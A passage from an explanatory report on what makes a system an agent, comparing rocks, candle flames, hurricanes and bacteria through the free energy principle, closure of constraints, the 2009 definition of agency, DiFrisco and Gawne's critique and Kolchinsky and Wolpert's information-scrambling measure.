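| Strange | It is conservative, and its active states don't directly affect its internal states | It looks as if it infers its own actions, which gives it apparent agency |

Because the blanket hides a particle's internal states, outsiders can detect them only through their effects on active states. Friston and colleagues conclude that claims about inference can concern only active particles, and they say this rules out any form of panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. But they still model the interior of an inert particle as a Bayesian filter, a statistical procedure that estimates a hidden quantity from a stream of noisy readings. The mathematics of inference therefore applies to an inert particle too, though nothing the particle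 does could confirm the description.

Friston and colleagues treat strange particles as candidates for agents. In their example, a fish's internal states in effect predict that food will arrive at its mouth, and its swimming makes the prediction come true. To an observer, the fish is looking for food. Friston and colleagues say that such particles only *look as if* they have agency. They also allow for degrees, and attribute a weak form of "sentient behaviour" to a thermostat.

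A rock is inert if it has no active states, but van Es and Kirchhoff think even a pebble has them, because it gives off heat and shifts the pebbles around it. They suggest treating the pebble's surface molecules as sensory states, the layer beneath as active states and the rest as internal states.

On this division, the pebble is an active particle. It is probably also a conservative one, since Friston and colleagues say that arguably all large particles are. It should then look as if it seeks preferred sensations, but in this theory a preferred sensation is just a typical one, so a beach pebble "prefers" the temperatures usual on its beach. The pebble is not a strange particle, because molecules in the active layer push directly on those further in. The principle's category of apparent agents therefore excludes the pebble only because of how its layers affect one another, not because it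 lasts without an energy supply.

Friston's 2019 monograph distinguished inert from active particles differently. According to van Es and Kirchhoff, he used information length, which is low for things whose internal states hardly vary. They object that a whole shingle beach could have a greater information length than a single pebble, because its countless pebbles respond differently to waves and weather. A large enough beach might have an information length similar to a bacterium's.

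### Mere and adaptive active inference

In 2018, Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues had already drawn another distinction, between "mere" and "adaptive" active inference. If two pendulum clocks hang from the same beam, their swings can fall into step, and the state of one then carries information about the other. This is mere active inference, and pebbles are capable of it too. Adaptive active inference requires a system to change how it interacts with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it stops swimming and tumbles. In the terms used so far, only the adaptive kind involves regulation.

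Van Es and Kirchhoff later treated this ability as a consequence of autonomy, their condition that a system's processes must keep one another going. In a cell, metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange feeds the metabolism. In their example of a pebble in a river, the water moves the pebble and the movement wears it down against hard objects, but none of this keeps the water flowing, so the pebble isn't autonomous.

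This is a fair description of how a pebble gets its shape, but abrasion wears the pebble away and doesn't explain what holds it together. The bonds between its atoms hold it together, and, as with the granite, one could say that they support one another. But the condition also requires that each process would stop without this support. This is the better reason to exclude the pebble, because its bonds need no renewal.

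### Does the principle cover too much?

Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright (2018) and Thomas van Es (2020) doubted that a principle as general as the free energy principle could explain what is special about organisms. Its defenders have sometimes given them reason for doubt. Nave quotes Friston and two co-authors, who wrote in 2019 that snowflakes and solar systems follow "an inevitable and irreversible path to disorder", while organisms keep returning to the same states. But planets also return to the same states, and in his monograph of the same year Friston jokingly offers a theory of every "thing".

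One reply is to accept that the principle covers rocks as well as living things. Newton's laws do too, and nobody rejects them for failing to define life. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it means that a definition of agency must come from elsewhere. Friston, Wanja Wiese and Allan Hobson (2020) preferred to look for differences of degree, such as how far ahead a system's internal model extends. Nave thinks we must then either treat talk of inference as a convenient way to describe behaviour or accept that pendulums infer things too. She finds both options unacceptable for a theory that takes the purposes of living things to be real.

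A theorem that Friston and colleagues mention helps explain this generality. For any behaviour and any preferences, some set of prior beliefs makes the behaviour optimal. A pebble's stillness is therefore optimal given a prior belief that it will stay where it is. Flint had a similar worry about utility functions, because for any system someone could invent one that makes it look like an optimizer.

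In the more recent *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, the engineer Bert de Vries (2026) proposes using the principle to design robots that must cope with limited power and time. He claims only that systems that maintain their structure and functions can, under suitable assumptions, "be described as if" they minimise variational free energy. Designing robots this way doesn't require the principle to identify agents, because the designer has already decided to build one. De Vries reports no benchmark comparisons with other methods, so his paper can't show whether such robots would perform better.

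### Do the assumptions hold?

Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2022) raised the opposite concern, that the principle applies to very few systems. They studied some of the simplest candidates, in which all influences are linear and weak, and found the Markov blankets that the principle needs only in a narrow range of settings. Those settings required a symmetry between perception and action that is very unusual in living things.

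A small example shows why. Suppose an external variable affects a blanket variable, which affects an internal one, and nothing acts in the other direction. Each variable also drifts back towards zero and receives the same amount of random noise. If every rate is 1, the external and internal variables still have a correlation of about −0.04 given the blanket variable's current value. This correlation remains because the internal variable also depends on earlier blanket values, which the current value doesn't determine.

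The correlation disappears if neighbouring variables influence each other equally, and weakly enough for the system to settle. This is roughly true of a rock at equilibrium, whose atoms exert equal and opposite forces on one another. If the forces reach only the nearest atoms, a complete layer of atoms forms an exact Markov blanket. This version of the principle therefore fits rocks better than the organisms it was meant to explain.

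The "path integral" version that Friston and colleagues published in 2022 avoids the problem by using a system's whole history instead of its state at one moment. In the example, the external and internal histories are independent given the blanket's full history. This version also doesn't assume a steady state. It still requires that different blanket histories lead to different most likely internal histories, and for nonlinear systems Friston and colleagues argue only that this should often be true. Dropping the steady-state assumption weakens the connection with persistence, because the steady state tied a thing's existence to a fixed set of probable states.

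### Nave's criticism

Nave argues that a fixed set of possible states is the wrong way to describe an organism, because organisms develop new kinds of behaviour that nobody could have listed in advance. She illustrates this with a joke about someone who records her behaviour for several weeks, finds that she mostly makes and drinks coffee, and concludes that they can predict the rest of her life.

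She supports this with Stuart Kauffman's calculation that making every possible protein of 200 amino acids just once would take 10³⁹ times the present age of the universe. Which proteins exist therefore depends on history. This is a problem for early versions of the principle, which assumed that a system's starting state would eventually stop affecting it. Later versions require only that the probabilities of a system's states stay constant while it exists. Nave thinks this is still too strict for something that grows and changes.

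Nave also uses the control centre of Britain's electricity grid to show what she thinks is missing. The centre keeps the transmission lines at about 400 kilovolts by adjusting supply and demand. It depends partly on its own success, since a long blackout would eventually use up its backup power and shut it down. But its wires and transistors would survive, and it could start again when the power returned. In this respect it resembles the rock, however well it predicts demand. A bacterium deprived of energy loses the structure it would need to restart. Nave concludes that the principle treats organisms as though they were machines with stable parts. She developed the case against the principle in a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Her own account of life uses closure of constraints, which the next section explains.

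A defender could answer that the steady state is only an approximation over a limited time. Van Es and Kirchhoff say this too, and give the 24-hour body clock as an example of a suitable period. They also acknowledge that a butterfly leaving its cocoon has undergone a massive change of state. Friston and colleagues assume only that a system's equations stay the same over a short enough time, and attribute learning to slower changes. This answer works for predicting what an organism will do today, but it doesn't explain what makes the caterpillar and the butterfly the same organism, since they don't share a set of typical states.

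### A cubic metre of rock

In an online discussion of agency, a supporter of the principle proposed a simpler reason to exclude rocks. On this view, a cubic metre of air has plenty of internal states but no lasting boundary. A cubic metre of rock has a lasting boundary but no interior in the informational sense, because anything that affects the surface passes through to the middle. Pushing on one side moves the whole block, and cutting off a layer exposes more rock. An organism has both a boundary and an interior, and cutting through its surface can kill it.

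Another participant replied that one can draw a Markov blanket around the rock's surface like any other, and the atoms inside will be independent of the outside given that surface. The physics supports this reply, because the block has no interior only if we describe it as perfectly rigid. A push crosses a metre of granite in about a fifth of a millisecond, but heat takes a few days to reach the centre. After a warm week and one cold night, the surface is cold while the middle is still warm, so the interior holds information about past weather that the current surface temperature doesn't.

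The same participant suspected that black holes would pass the test, because their internal state doesn't simply mirror what falls in. The supporter speculated that a black hole might be an agent whose actions are all internal. Friston and colleagues use the interior of a black hole as an example of an inert particle, for which nobody could observe any inference.

Other participants questioned the supporter's broader claim that an agent must observe and learn about its environment to persist. One had looked for a proof and found only one worked example, which didn't obviously generalise. Another suggested that bacteria in perfectly uniform surroundings might evolve to lose all their machinery for sensing and learning but would still have to maintain their bodies. The supporter accepted that a thing can also persist by becoming a very hard rock, but said it would then no longer be an agent.

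## Is maintaining oneself enough to be an agent?

Requiring strict self-maintenance rules out the rock but lets in candle flames and hurricanes. A hurricane's winds speed up evaporation from a warm sea. The vapour rises near the centre and condenses, which releases heat. The warmed air keeps rising, the pressure at the surface drops, and the low pressure draws in more wind. Over land the storm gets much less vapour and usually dies down within a day or two. Like a flame, it therefore depends on a supply of energy and helps to maintain it.

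Babcock and McShea allow hurricanes some agency, but most people don't. According to the essay in Quanta Magazine, living things have goals, whereas "hurricanes just are". Anyone who agrees and still wants a functional definition has to say what a bacterium does that a hurricane doesn't.

### Kauffman's self-copying engine

Stuart Kauffman meant his two conditions, replication and a thermodynamic work cycle, to cover every free-living organism, as he wrote in his essay for Edge. His book *Investigations* (2000) describes an imaginary chemical system that would meet both conditions without being a cell.

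The system contains a six-unit strand of DNA that holds two three-unit pieces side by side until they join into another six-unit strand. Left alone, this reaction would slow down and reach equilibrium. Kauffman drives it further by coupling it to the splitting of pyrophosphate, a small molecule that releases energy when split. Light then supplies the energy to rebuild the pyrophosphate, and the cycle can start again. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski had made a self-copying strand of this length in 1986, but the rest of the cycle was hypothetical.

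Kauffman's conditions exclude the hurricane and the flame for different reasons. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel has analysed a mature hurricane as a heat engine that takes in heat from the sea at about 300 kelvin and gives off heat high in the atmosphere at about 200 kelvin. An ideal engine between those temperatures turns a third of the heat it takes in into work. So the hurricane arguably has a work cycle, but it fails Kauffman's test because it doesn't replicate. A flame has no obvious work cycle, although it does multiply, since one candle can light another. The new flame inherits nothing from the old one, because its size and colour depend on its own wick and wax.

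Replication looks like the wrong way to exclude the hurricane. If hurricanes budded off smaller hurricanes, they would still not seem to be *doing* anything. The work cycle is more relevant because it concerns how a system uses energy. Kauffman developed this idea with the example of a cannon. Gunpowder that explodes in the open scatters its energy in all directions, but in a barrel it pushes the ball one way. Getting work out of the powder therefore takes a barrel, and making the barrel also took work. A cell uses some of the energy it releases to build the structures that channel the release.

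### Constraints that produce one another

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio made this idea precise in "Biological organisation as closure of constraints" (2015), and Mossio and Álvaro Moreno built a general theory of organisms on it in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). In *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), García-Valdecasas places it among the recent modifications of Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis.

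Montévil and Mossio define a *constraint* as something that changes how a process goes while the process leaves it unchanged. A blood vessel, for example, directs the flow of blood and is still the same a heartbeat later. This is true only over a limited time, because vessels wear out over months and years and the body has to repair them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels the process that repairs or replaces the first. A set of constraints has *closure* when each member depends on at least one other and has at least one other depending on it.

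Three parts of a bacterium are enough to show how this works.

| Constraint | What it does | What its replacement depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cell membrane | Keeps amino acids and fuel molecules inside | Enzymes that make lipids, the membrane's material |
| Lipid-making enzymes | Speed up the reactions that build lipids | Ribosomes, which build all the cell's proteins |
| Ribosomes | Join amino acids in the right order | The membrane, which holds in the amino acids and fuel |

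A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids per second, so it makes an enzyme of 300 amino acids in about 15 seconds. The ribosome is unchanged afterwards and can start on the next protein. But a growing cell also needs more ribosomes, and the proteins in each one contain about 7,300 amino acids, which would take a single ribosome about six minutes to assemble. If an antibiotic such as chloramphenicol stops the ribosomes, the existing enzymes go on making lipids for a while, but the cell can't replace those enzymes.

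Closure of constraints requires more than a cycle in which each step supplies the next. Mossio and Moreno deny that the water cycle has closure, because clouds, rain, rivers and the sea pass water along but don't build the structures that direct one another. They treat flames and hurricanes as producing only one constraint, the overall pattern of flow, which acts back on the surroundings that feed it. A candle's wick is also a constraint, since it channels the wax, but the flame doesn't produce the wick.

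The number of constraints a hurricane produces depends partly on how we describe it. A meteorologist can distinguish the wall of cloud around the eye, the warm core inside it and the inflow near the sea surface, which all affect one another. Moreno and Mossio would have to show that these are aspects of one pattern, and that none of them stays fixed while it channels a process that renews another. That seems defensible, since all three change together, but it requires an argument about storms in addition to the definition.

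Closure describes how an organism holds together, and a cell could have it without acting on its surroundings. Moreno therefore thinks agency requires more than closure. He told Quanta Magazine that organisms can also modify their environments, and he counts moving to a place with different conditions as a way of doing this.

### Trouble ahead

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, found a similar gap in the theory of autopoiesis. A system is autopoietic for as long as it keeps producing itself. Because this is all-or-nothing, the theory as it stood couldn't describe a system that is still intact but getting into difficulty.

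Di Paolo fills the gap with two ideas, precariousness and adaptivity. A process is *precarious* if it would run down without the other processes that support it, a condition van Es and Kirchhoff set for autonomy. A candle flame is precarious in this sense, so the idea doesn't exclude it. *Adaptivity*, which Di Paolo introduced in a 2005 paper, is the ability to tell whether one is heading towards or away from the limits of survival, and to change course before reaching them.

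Suppose two cells each have 60 units of stored energy and use 2 units per minute, so both will die in half an hour if nothing changes. One drifts. The other detects that its store is falling, swims in a new direction and finds food that supplies 3 units per minute, so its store rises by 1 unit per minute. Both cells are equally alive and producing themselves at the start, but only the one that changed direction is adaptive.

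A thing can recover from a disturbance without being an agent. A candle flame straightens after a draught because hot gas rises, and it does this in the same way whether the candle is new or about to run out of wax. Nothing in the flame distinguishes a trend that could put it out from a harmless one.

### The 2009 definition

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, combined these ideas into a definition. They complained that existing definitions rely on words such as "action", "goal" and "perception", which need as much explaining as "agent". They started from a rough description that most people could agree on: an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they drew three conditions.

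*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can treat a desk, a lamp and a computer as one workplace, but only their use to someone makes them a unit. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a physical force can lump parts together without settling what belongs to the system. They discuss the nucleus of an atom and a planetary system, but the same argument would apply to the forces that hold the granite together.

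*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it. Asking who supplies the energy gives the wrong answer for a gliding bird, as it did in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's scheme. Statistics about which changes come first don't work well either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in nearly the same way, and the difference lies in a fraction of a second before the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker requirement, which they express in three equations:

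d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *p* stands for some of the conditions that affect how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment influence each other. The third equation, which applies only some of the time, is asymmetrical because the agent changes the conditions and the environment typically doesn't. The diver's muscles change *p* by removing the support of the ground, and after that gravity causes nearly all of the motion.

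*Normativity* means that the system regulates the interaction according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions because they follow no such norm. Conversely, a mother cat that warms her kitten meets one of the kitten's needs, but the kitten isn't the agent because the mother does the warming.

The full definition describes an organisation that would produce all three features. It has two parts:

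- The system is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and each would tend to run down if it were isolated. The network also depends on conditions in its environment.
- The system changes the constraints on its exchange with the environment, and this helps to maintain some of the processes that make it up.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to a bacterium but not to a rock, a ball or a flame. The table extends their method to those cases.

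| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on a beach | No: its bonds need no renewal | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | No: it would last without the valley | No: gravity and the slope set its course | No: it can't fail to obey them |
| Candle flame | Yes: heating, melting and burning sustain one another | Doubtful | Partly: its exchanges help it last, but it doesn't regulate them |
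| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rock and the ball fail because they aren't individuals, and it makes little sense to speak of asymmetry or normativity without an individual to have them. The flame is harder to exclude because its processes form the kind of network the definition describes. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a cell undergoing passive osmosis, in which water or dissolved substances drift across the membrane, satisfies normativity if the result benefits the cell. By that standard, the inflow of oxygen satisfies it for the flame. They also say that Parkinson's tremors satisfy asymmetry because the person's body supplies the energy and drives the movement. The flame seems to satisfy asymmetry too, since it drives its own draught.

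The definition can therefore exclude a candle flame only if the flame doesn't change the constraints on its exchange with its surroundings. But a modern candle wick is braided so that it curls as it burns. The tip bends out to the hot edge of the flame and burns away, which stops the wick from getting so long that the flame smokes. The flame thus changes a constraint on its own fuel supply in a way that helps it burn steadily. Read literally, the definition seems to include the flame.

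A defender can reply that the candle maker arranged this, because the braid does the regulating and the flame didn't make the braid. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this reply in a footnote, where they count a part that regulates by a fixed norm, independently of the system's current state and organisation, as a constraint from outside.

But that footnote also casts doubt on whether the bacterium is an agent. In experiments published in 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The receptors respond to the chemical itself, whether or not it feeds the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues limit their verdict to a bacterium whose chemical steering depends on its metabolism, which is the case for some bacterial behaviour but not for the behaviour Adler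 observed.

Closure of constraints again offers the best way to separate the two cases. *E. coli* builds its own receptors and flagella, using energy and materials from the food they help it find, whereas a flame doesn't make its wick. On this reading, an agent must maintain its own regulator. The two parts of the 2009 definition don't quite say that, but the idea fits the definition's purpose and excludes the flame without excluding ordinary *E. coli*.

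### From lasting to being good for something

The hardest step in the argument concerns norms. Barandiaran and colleagues reason that because a cell continues only if its reactions go a certain way, some conditions are good for it and others bad, and there is something it *ought* to do. They quote Hans Jonas's claim that "to be" is the intrinsic goal of metabolism.

A cell will die without sugar, but it doesn't follow that the cell ought to find sugar, any more than it follows that a cloud ought to stay cool because warmth would make it evaporate. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves say that planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature, and the same is true of a flame. When its oxygen runs out it stops, as the laws of combustion require, and no flame remains for which this could be bad. Self-maintenance alone gives conditions for lasting, but nothing can violate them, because a thing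 that doesn't meet them ceases to exist.

Regulation makes mistakes possible. A bacterium swimming towards a useless chemical is still alive, and its receptors are steering it as they would towards food. It is making a mistake because its steering isn't achieving what it usually does. A thermostat next to a hot lamp makes a similar mistake and leaves the room cold. But the bacterium may starve if it keeps making its mistake, whereas the thermostat will be no worse off.

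Self-maintenance and regulation together set a standard that a system can fail to meet while it still exists, and failing to meet it has consequences for that same system. This is a reasonable thin sense of "good for the bacterium", but it does not show that the bacterium has any reason to go on existing. Someone can accept every fact about its metabolism and still deny that its survival matters, to it or to anyone. Jonas's claim about the goal of metabolism assumes that its survival does matter.

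*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), an article in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*, takes up a more tractable question: how a norm could influence what happens. It follows the philosopher James Barham in separating this from the question of which things norms apply to. The article requires that a system respond in the present to differences between better and worse, so behaviour that merely happens to be beneficial doesn't count. It then compares three simple models.

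In 2014, Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert published a mathematical model of a metabolism whose chemicals catalyse their own production from food. For states in which the network would otherwise collapse, they calculated the smallest constant increase in food that would prevent it. They call the resulting map of needs a *normative field*.

A simpler equation of the same general type shows the idea. Let *A* be the amount of catalyst and *F* the amount of food, with

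rate of change of *A* = *F* × *A*²/(1 + *A*²) − *A*

The catalyst grows when *F* is greater than (1 + *A*²)/*A*. If *F* is 2.5, a network with *A* above 0.5 recovers and settles at 2, while one with *A* below 0.5 dwindles to nothing. At *A* = 0.4, the network recovers only if food rises by more than 0.4, to above 2.9. At *A* = 0.25, food has to rise by more than 1.75. The extra food needed ranks these states from bad to worse, and it is set by the chemistry rather than by an observer's preferences.

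But nothing in the equation makes the network look for food. The field describes what would save the network but has no effect on it. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge the same gap in their own model, where they had to add the food-seeking behaviour separately. *The Challenge of Normativity* gives a human example. High radiation is certainly bad for us, but we can't sense it, so its badness doesn't guide what we do. One could also draw up a field for a candle flame, which goes out when oxygen falls below roughly 16% of the air, and calculate how much more oxygen it needs as it dies. So having a normative field can't be what distinguishes an agent from a flame.

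The next model looks far more like an animal than a flame does. Experimenters put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and apply 26,000 volts. After about 40 seconds the beads join into a branching tree that touches the rim, and the rate of entropy production rises sharply. The tree repairs itself when damaged and changes shape to get round obstacles. It also sweeps back and forth, collecting electric charge from the surface of the oil.

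The experimenters describe the tree as following the rule "behave so as to persist". *The Challenge of Normativity* suggests that the tree may really be moving towards higher rates of entropy production, which happens to preserve it in the conditions of the experiment. (Crecraft called the general principle behind this explanation controversial.) To judge whether the tree directs itself, the article considers which influences on the tree's behaviour the tree affects in turn. The tree changes the distribution of charge on the oil but not the voltage, which the experimenters control. The article leaves open whether this makes the tree autonomous.

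The remaining model is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system proposed by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. In it, two chemical processes keep each other from running to completion. *The Challenge of Normativity* finds that the autogen can rebuild itself but lacks the bead tree's flexible responses.

The article concludes from the comparison that a simple organism can follow a norm by proxy. The organism only needs to respond to something that usually accompanies what sustains it, as long as the processes that make up the organism direct the response. This fits *E. coli* well and explains how the cell can make mistakes, since a proxy such as the presence of a certain chemical does not always indicate food. The article cautions that every theory of this type, including its own, may fail to account for growth, novelty or anything else that changes an organism into something new, because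 norms of endurance require an organism to stay what it is.

### DiFrisco and Gawne's objection

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that agency, understood as something present in all organisms, is "a concept without a research program". They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and a kind that depends on mental representations of goals, which only some animals have. They see no third kind, shared by yeast, ferns and mammals, for a theory of agency to describe.

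On this account, the flame and the hurricane lack goals because they have no history of natural selection, so the explanation doesn't need to mention self-maintenance. Selection also explains mistakes. Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Selection favoured insects that responded to certain cues, and people later made shiny surfaces that give the same cues.

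DiFrisco and Gawne object that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. If a stem cell turns into a blood cell, one can say that was its goal, but one can say the same of dying if it dies instead. Nagel's marks of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity, don't identify the goal either, because animals reach death despite interruptions and from many starting points, and nobody takes death to be their goal.

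Their most telling example is the antechinus, a small Australian marsupial. In the breeding season the males mate so intensely that they develop anaemia, bleeding in the gut and heavy loads of parasites, and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. Mating is therefore bad for the male's self-maintenance, but it succeeds by the standard of natural selection because it leaves more offspring.

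This is awkward for the 2009 definition, because searching for a mate is clearly a case of doing something. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the male's behaviour might maintain a different self-sustaining network while it ruins his body, since they allow many kinds, including habits and large patterns of brain activity. But if we can choose the network after seeing the behaviour, we can probably find one for almost anything an animal does, and the definition then excludes very little.

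DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the argument that, because agency evolved gradually, the simplest organisms must have had a weak form of it. They point out that flight evolved gradually too, but it would be silly to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

Like Millikan's theory of functions, their own account faces Bickhard's objection about the lion that came together by chance. Selection also can't start until there are things that last long enough to reproduce and pass on their features. A theory of self-maintenance might help explain how such things arose, even if it explains nothing more about the antechinus.

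One of DiFrisco and Gawne's main targets was *Bridging the explanatory gaps* (2022), by the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh. The three argued that approaches centred on genes leave gaps in explaining how traits develop, what organisms inherit and where new traits come from. They proposed to fill these gaps by studying how organisms respond to their conditions. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to what it encounters. This definition combines what this report calls self-maintenance and regulation.

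Sultan replied in Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal, and that there was "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about it. Agency in her sense is the physical outcome of natural processes and involves no conscious desire or intention, and she thinks we can test whether organisms have it. The science writer Philip Ball argued similarly in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He accepted that it would be bold to claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, and that such a claim would need strong evidence. But he thought DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism was too broad, and that agency can be real even though it arises from mechanisms.

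These replies answer the charge of mysticism better than the charge that the concept adds nothing to explanations. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientifically respectable account should locate agency among the causes of things and show that explanations can't do without it. Sultan's answer addresses the first standard, but DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint is mainly about the second.

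Sultan's own experiments show how hard the second is to settle. She and her colleagues found that seedlings of a common weed, *Polygonum persicaria*, grow longer roots in dry soil if their parent also grew in dry soil. A biologist who dislikes the word "agency" can accept this result and call it an evolved response that passes from parent to offspring. The philosopher Samir Okasha similarly told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently to different conditions. To show otherwise, Sultan and her colleagues would need a prediction that follows from their view and not from the ordinary theory of plasticity.

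A definition can still classify things correctly without predicting anything new. Self-maintenance and regulation together distinguish the bacterium from the flame, the hurricane and the rock, provided that the system also maintains whatever does the regulating. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this classification and still ask why biologists should call what distinguishes the bacterium "agency", a word that comes from talk about people and their intentions.

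## How can one test whether a thing keeps itself going, and how do borderline cases come out?

Cutting off the energy supply ends both a flame and a bacterium, so the cut-off test doesn't distinguish them. But the bacterium also depends on information about where the sugar is. Swimming feeds it only if its movements match the sugar's position, and it would probably starve if they matched some other position. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines a measure of this dependence that applies in principle to any physical system, including a rock.

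### The scrambling test

To use the measure, an investigator divides the world into a system and its surroundings, chooses a time span, and assigns a probability to each possible starting state of the two together. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the system's *viability* as the negative of its Shannon entropy at the end of that span. Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the system's state.

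They chose entropy because a thing has far more ways to be dead than alive. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. Nobody can list the living arrangements, but if a population of bacteria has very high entropy, few of its members can be alive.

Next, the investigator breaks any match between the systems and their surroundings while keeping the same mix of both, as if someone had shuffled a group of animals among one another's homes. The value of the information is then

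value = entropy after scrambling − entropy without scrambling

Suppose an organism has one live state and 1,024 equally likely dead states. Food is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the organism has one bit of information about which. With this bit, it always finds the food and survives, so its later entropy is 0. If the bit is scrambled, it is right only half the time, so the organism survives half the time. Its later entropy is then 6 bits: 1 bit for whether it is alive, plus 0.5 × 10 bits for which dead state it might be in. Scrambling the one bit about food therefore reduces the organism's viability by 6 bits. A rock that would stay in the same state with or without scrambling loses no viability.

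The value can also be negative. An organism that always swam away from the food would always die, which gives an entropy of 10 bits. Scrambling its information would lower the entropy to 6 bits, so the information has a value of −4 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as an advantage of the measure, because information that means something to a system should be able to mislead it.

Their own examples include swapping rocks between fields and waiting a year. Rocks change so slowly that about as many would crumble to dust as if they had not been moved, so the value of their information is "very low". Hurricanes moved to other warm parts of the Caribbean would also be much the same an hour later, even though they run on a flow of energy. But birds that remembered where they had hidden food could not find it if they were moved to a strange part of the forest, and more of them would die within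 the year.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also separate the information that matters for viability from the rest. In their computer model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. It has 2.32 bits of information, which specify exactly where the food is. But it can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three central places. Removing that distinction doesn't reduce viability, and leaves 1.37 bits that matter. Scrambling all the information reduces viability by 22.1 bits, a large loss because the model assigns a dead agent 100 bits of entropy.

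The same paper also has a version for information that a system lacks at the start and picks up as it goes, such as a bacterium's information about where sugar is. This version scrambles *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the present surroundings help predict the system's next state once its present state is known. A scrambled bacterium would still run and tumble, but its turns would no longer depend on the sugar around it.

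### What the investigator has to choose

The result depends on the time span tested. Birds deprived of their hidden food would still look fine after an hour. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest spans from about a tenth of a second, our fastest reaction time, to about a hundred years.

The result also depends on which variables make up the system's state. If a bird's state includes which of 1,024 trees it is sitting in, a healthy bird that could be in any of them has 10 bits more entropy than one that never leaves its nest, so it counts as less viable even though it is no less alive.

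Low entropy is only a stand-in for survival. If all dead organisms in the example ended up in the same state, the one that always swam away from food would have an entropy of 0, the same as one that always survived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this problem. They also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure wouldn't show whether one had turned into the other.

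A rock can even get a high score for matching its surroundings when it did nothing to bring the match about. Suppose half the rocks in a sample are lumps of salt in a desert and half are lumps of granite in a rainforest. Left alone, they all last, and the only uncertainty is which kind a given rock is, or 1 bit. Shuffling the rocks between the two places puts half the salt in the rainforest, where it dissolves. If dissolved salt has 1,024 equally likely states, the entropy rises to 4 bits, so the match between rock and climate accounts for 3 bits. This match exists because rain has dissolved the salt in wetter places and left the salt in the desert.

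The version based on transfer entropy handles this case better. Once we know a lump in the sample is salt, knowing its surroundings doesn't help us predict whether it will still be salt tomorrow, so there is no information to scramble and the value is zero.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the more of this meaningful information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. Agency then comes in degrees, and both rocks and hurricanes have very little. This matches most people's judgement about hurricanes better than Babcock and McShea's theory does. But the test measures whether a thing needs information to last, not whether it needs energy. A candle flame in still air would probably score as low as a rock, so one still needs the cut-off test to tell whether something maintains itself in the strict sense.

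### Viable, precarious and terminal

Entropy describes a population and doesn't show how close an individual organism is to dying. The metabolic model behind the "normative field" described earlier can show this. In Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, a network dwindles to nothing if it has too little catalyst for the available food, as in the simplified equation. If food stays scarce enough, no network can last, however much catalyst it starts with.

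These results divide the living states into three regions. In the *viable* region, the network will survive if conditions stay the same. In the *precarious* region, it will die unless it gets more food. In the *terminal* region, it is still working but nothing can save it, for example because its membrane can't let food in fast enough. The usual single line between life and death leaves out the precarious region, where an organism is failing but could still recover.

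The normative field covers the precarious region, where more food can still save the network. Barandiaran and Egbert added food-seeking behaviour to the model, and they count it as following a norm if its effect correlates positively with the field.

In later work, Barandiaran used the field to classify failures. A trait is subfunctional if it helps, but too slowly, malfunctional if its effects don't correlate positively with the field, and nonfunctional if it has no effect. The draught of a dying flame seems subfunctional by these standards, because it brings in some oxygen but not enough.

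One could also draw these regions for a lump of salt. Salt takes up water from the air and dissolves when the humidity is above about 75%. A lump that has started to dissolve is precarious in the model's sense, since it will disappear unless the air dries out, and one could calculate how soon the air would have to dry. In dry air, the salt lasts without doing anything. Barandiaran and Egbert quote Hans Jonas's contrast between organisms and the "mere inertial persistence of a substance", but the regions alone don't show in which of these ways a thing lasts. In their model, the difference appears when the food runs out, because every network then dies.

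### Multiplying lifespan by complexity

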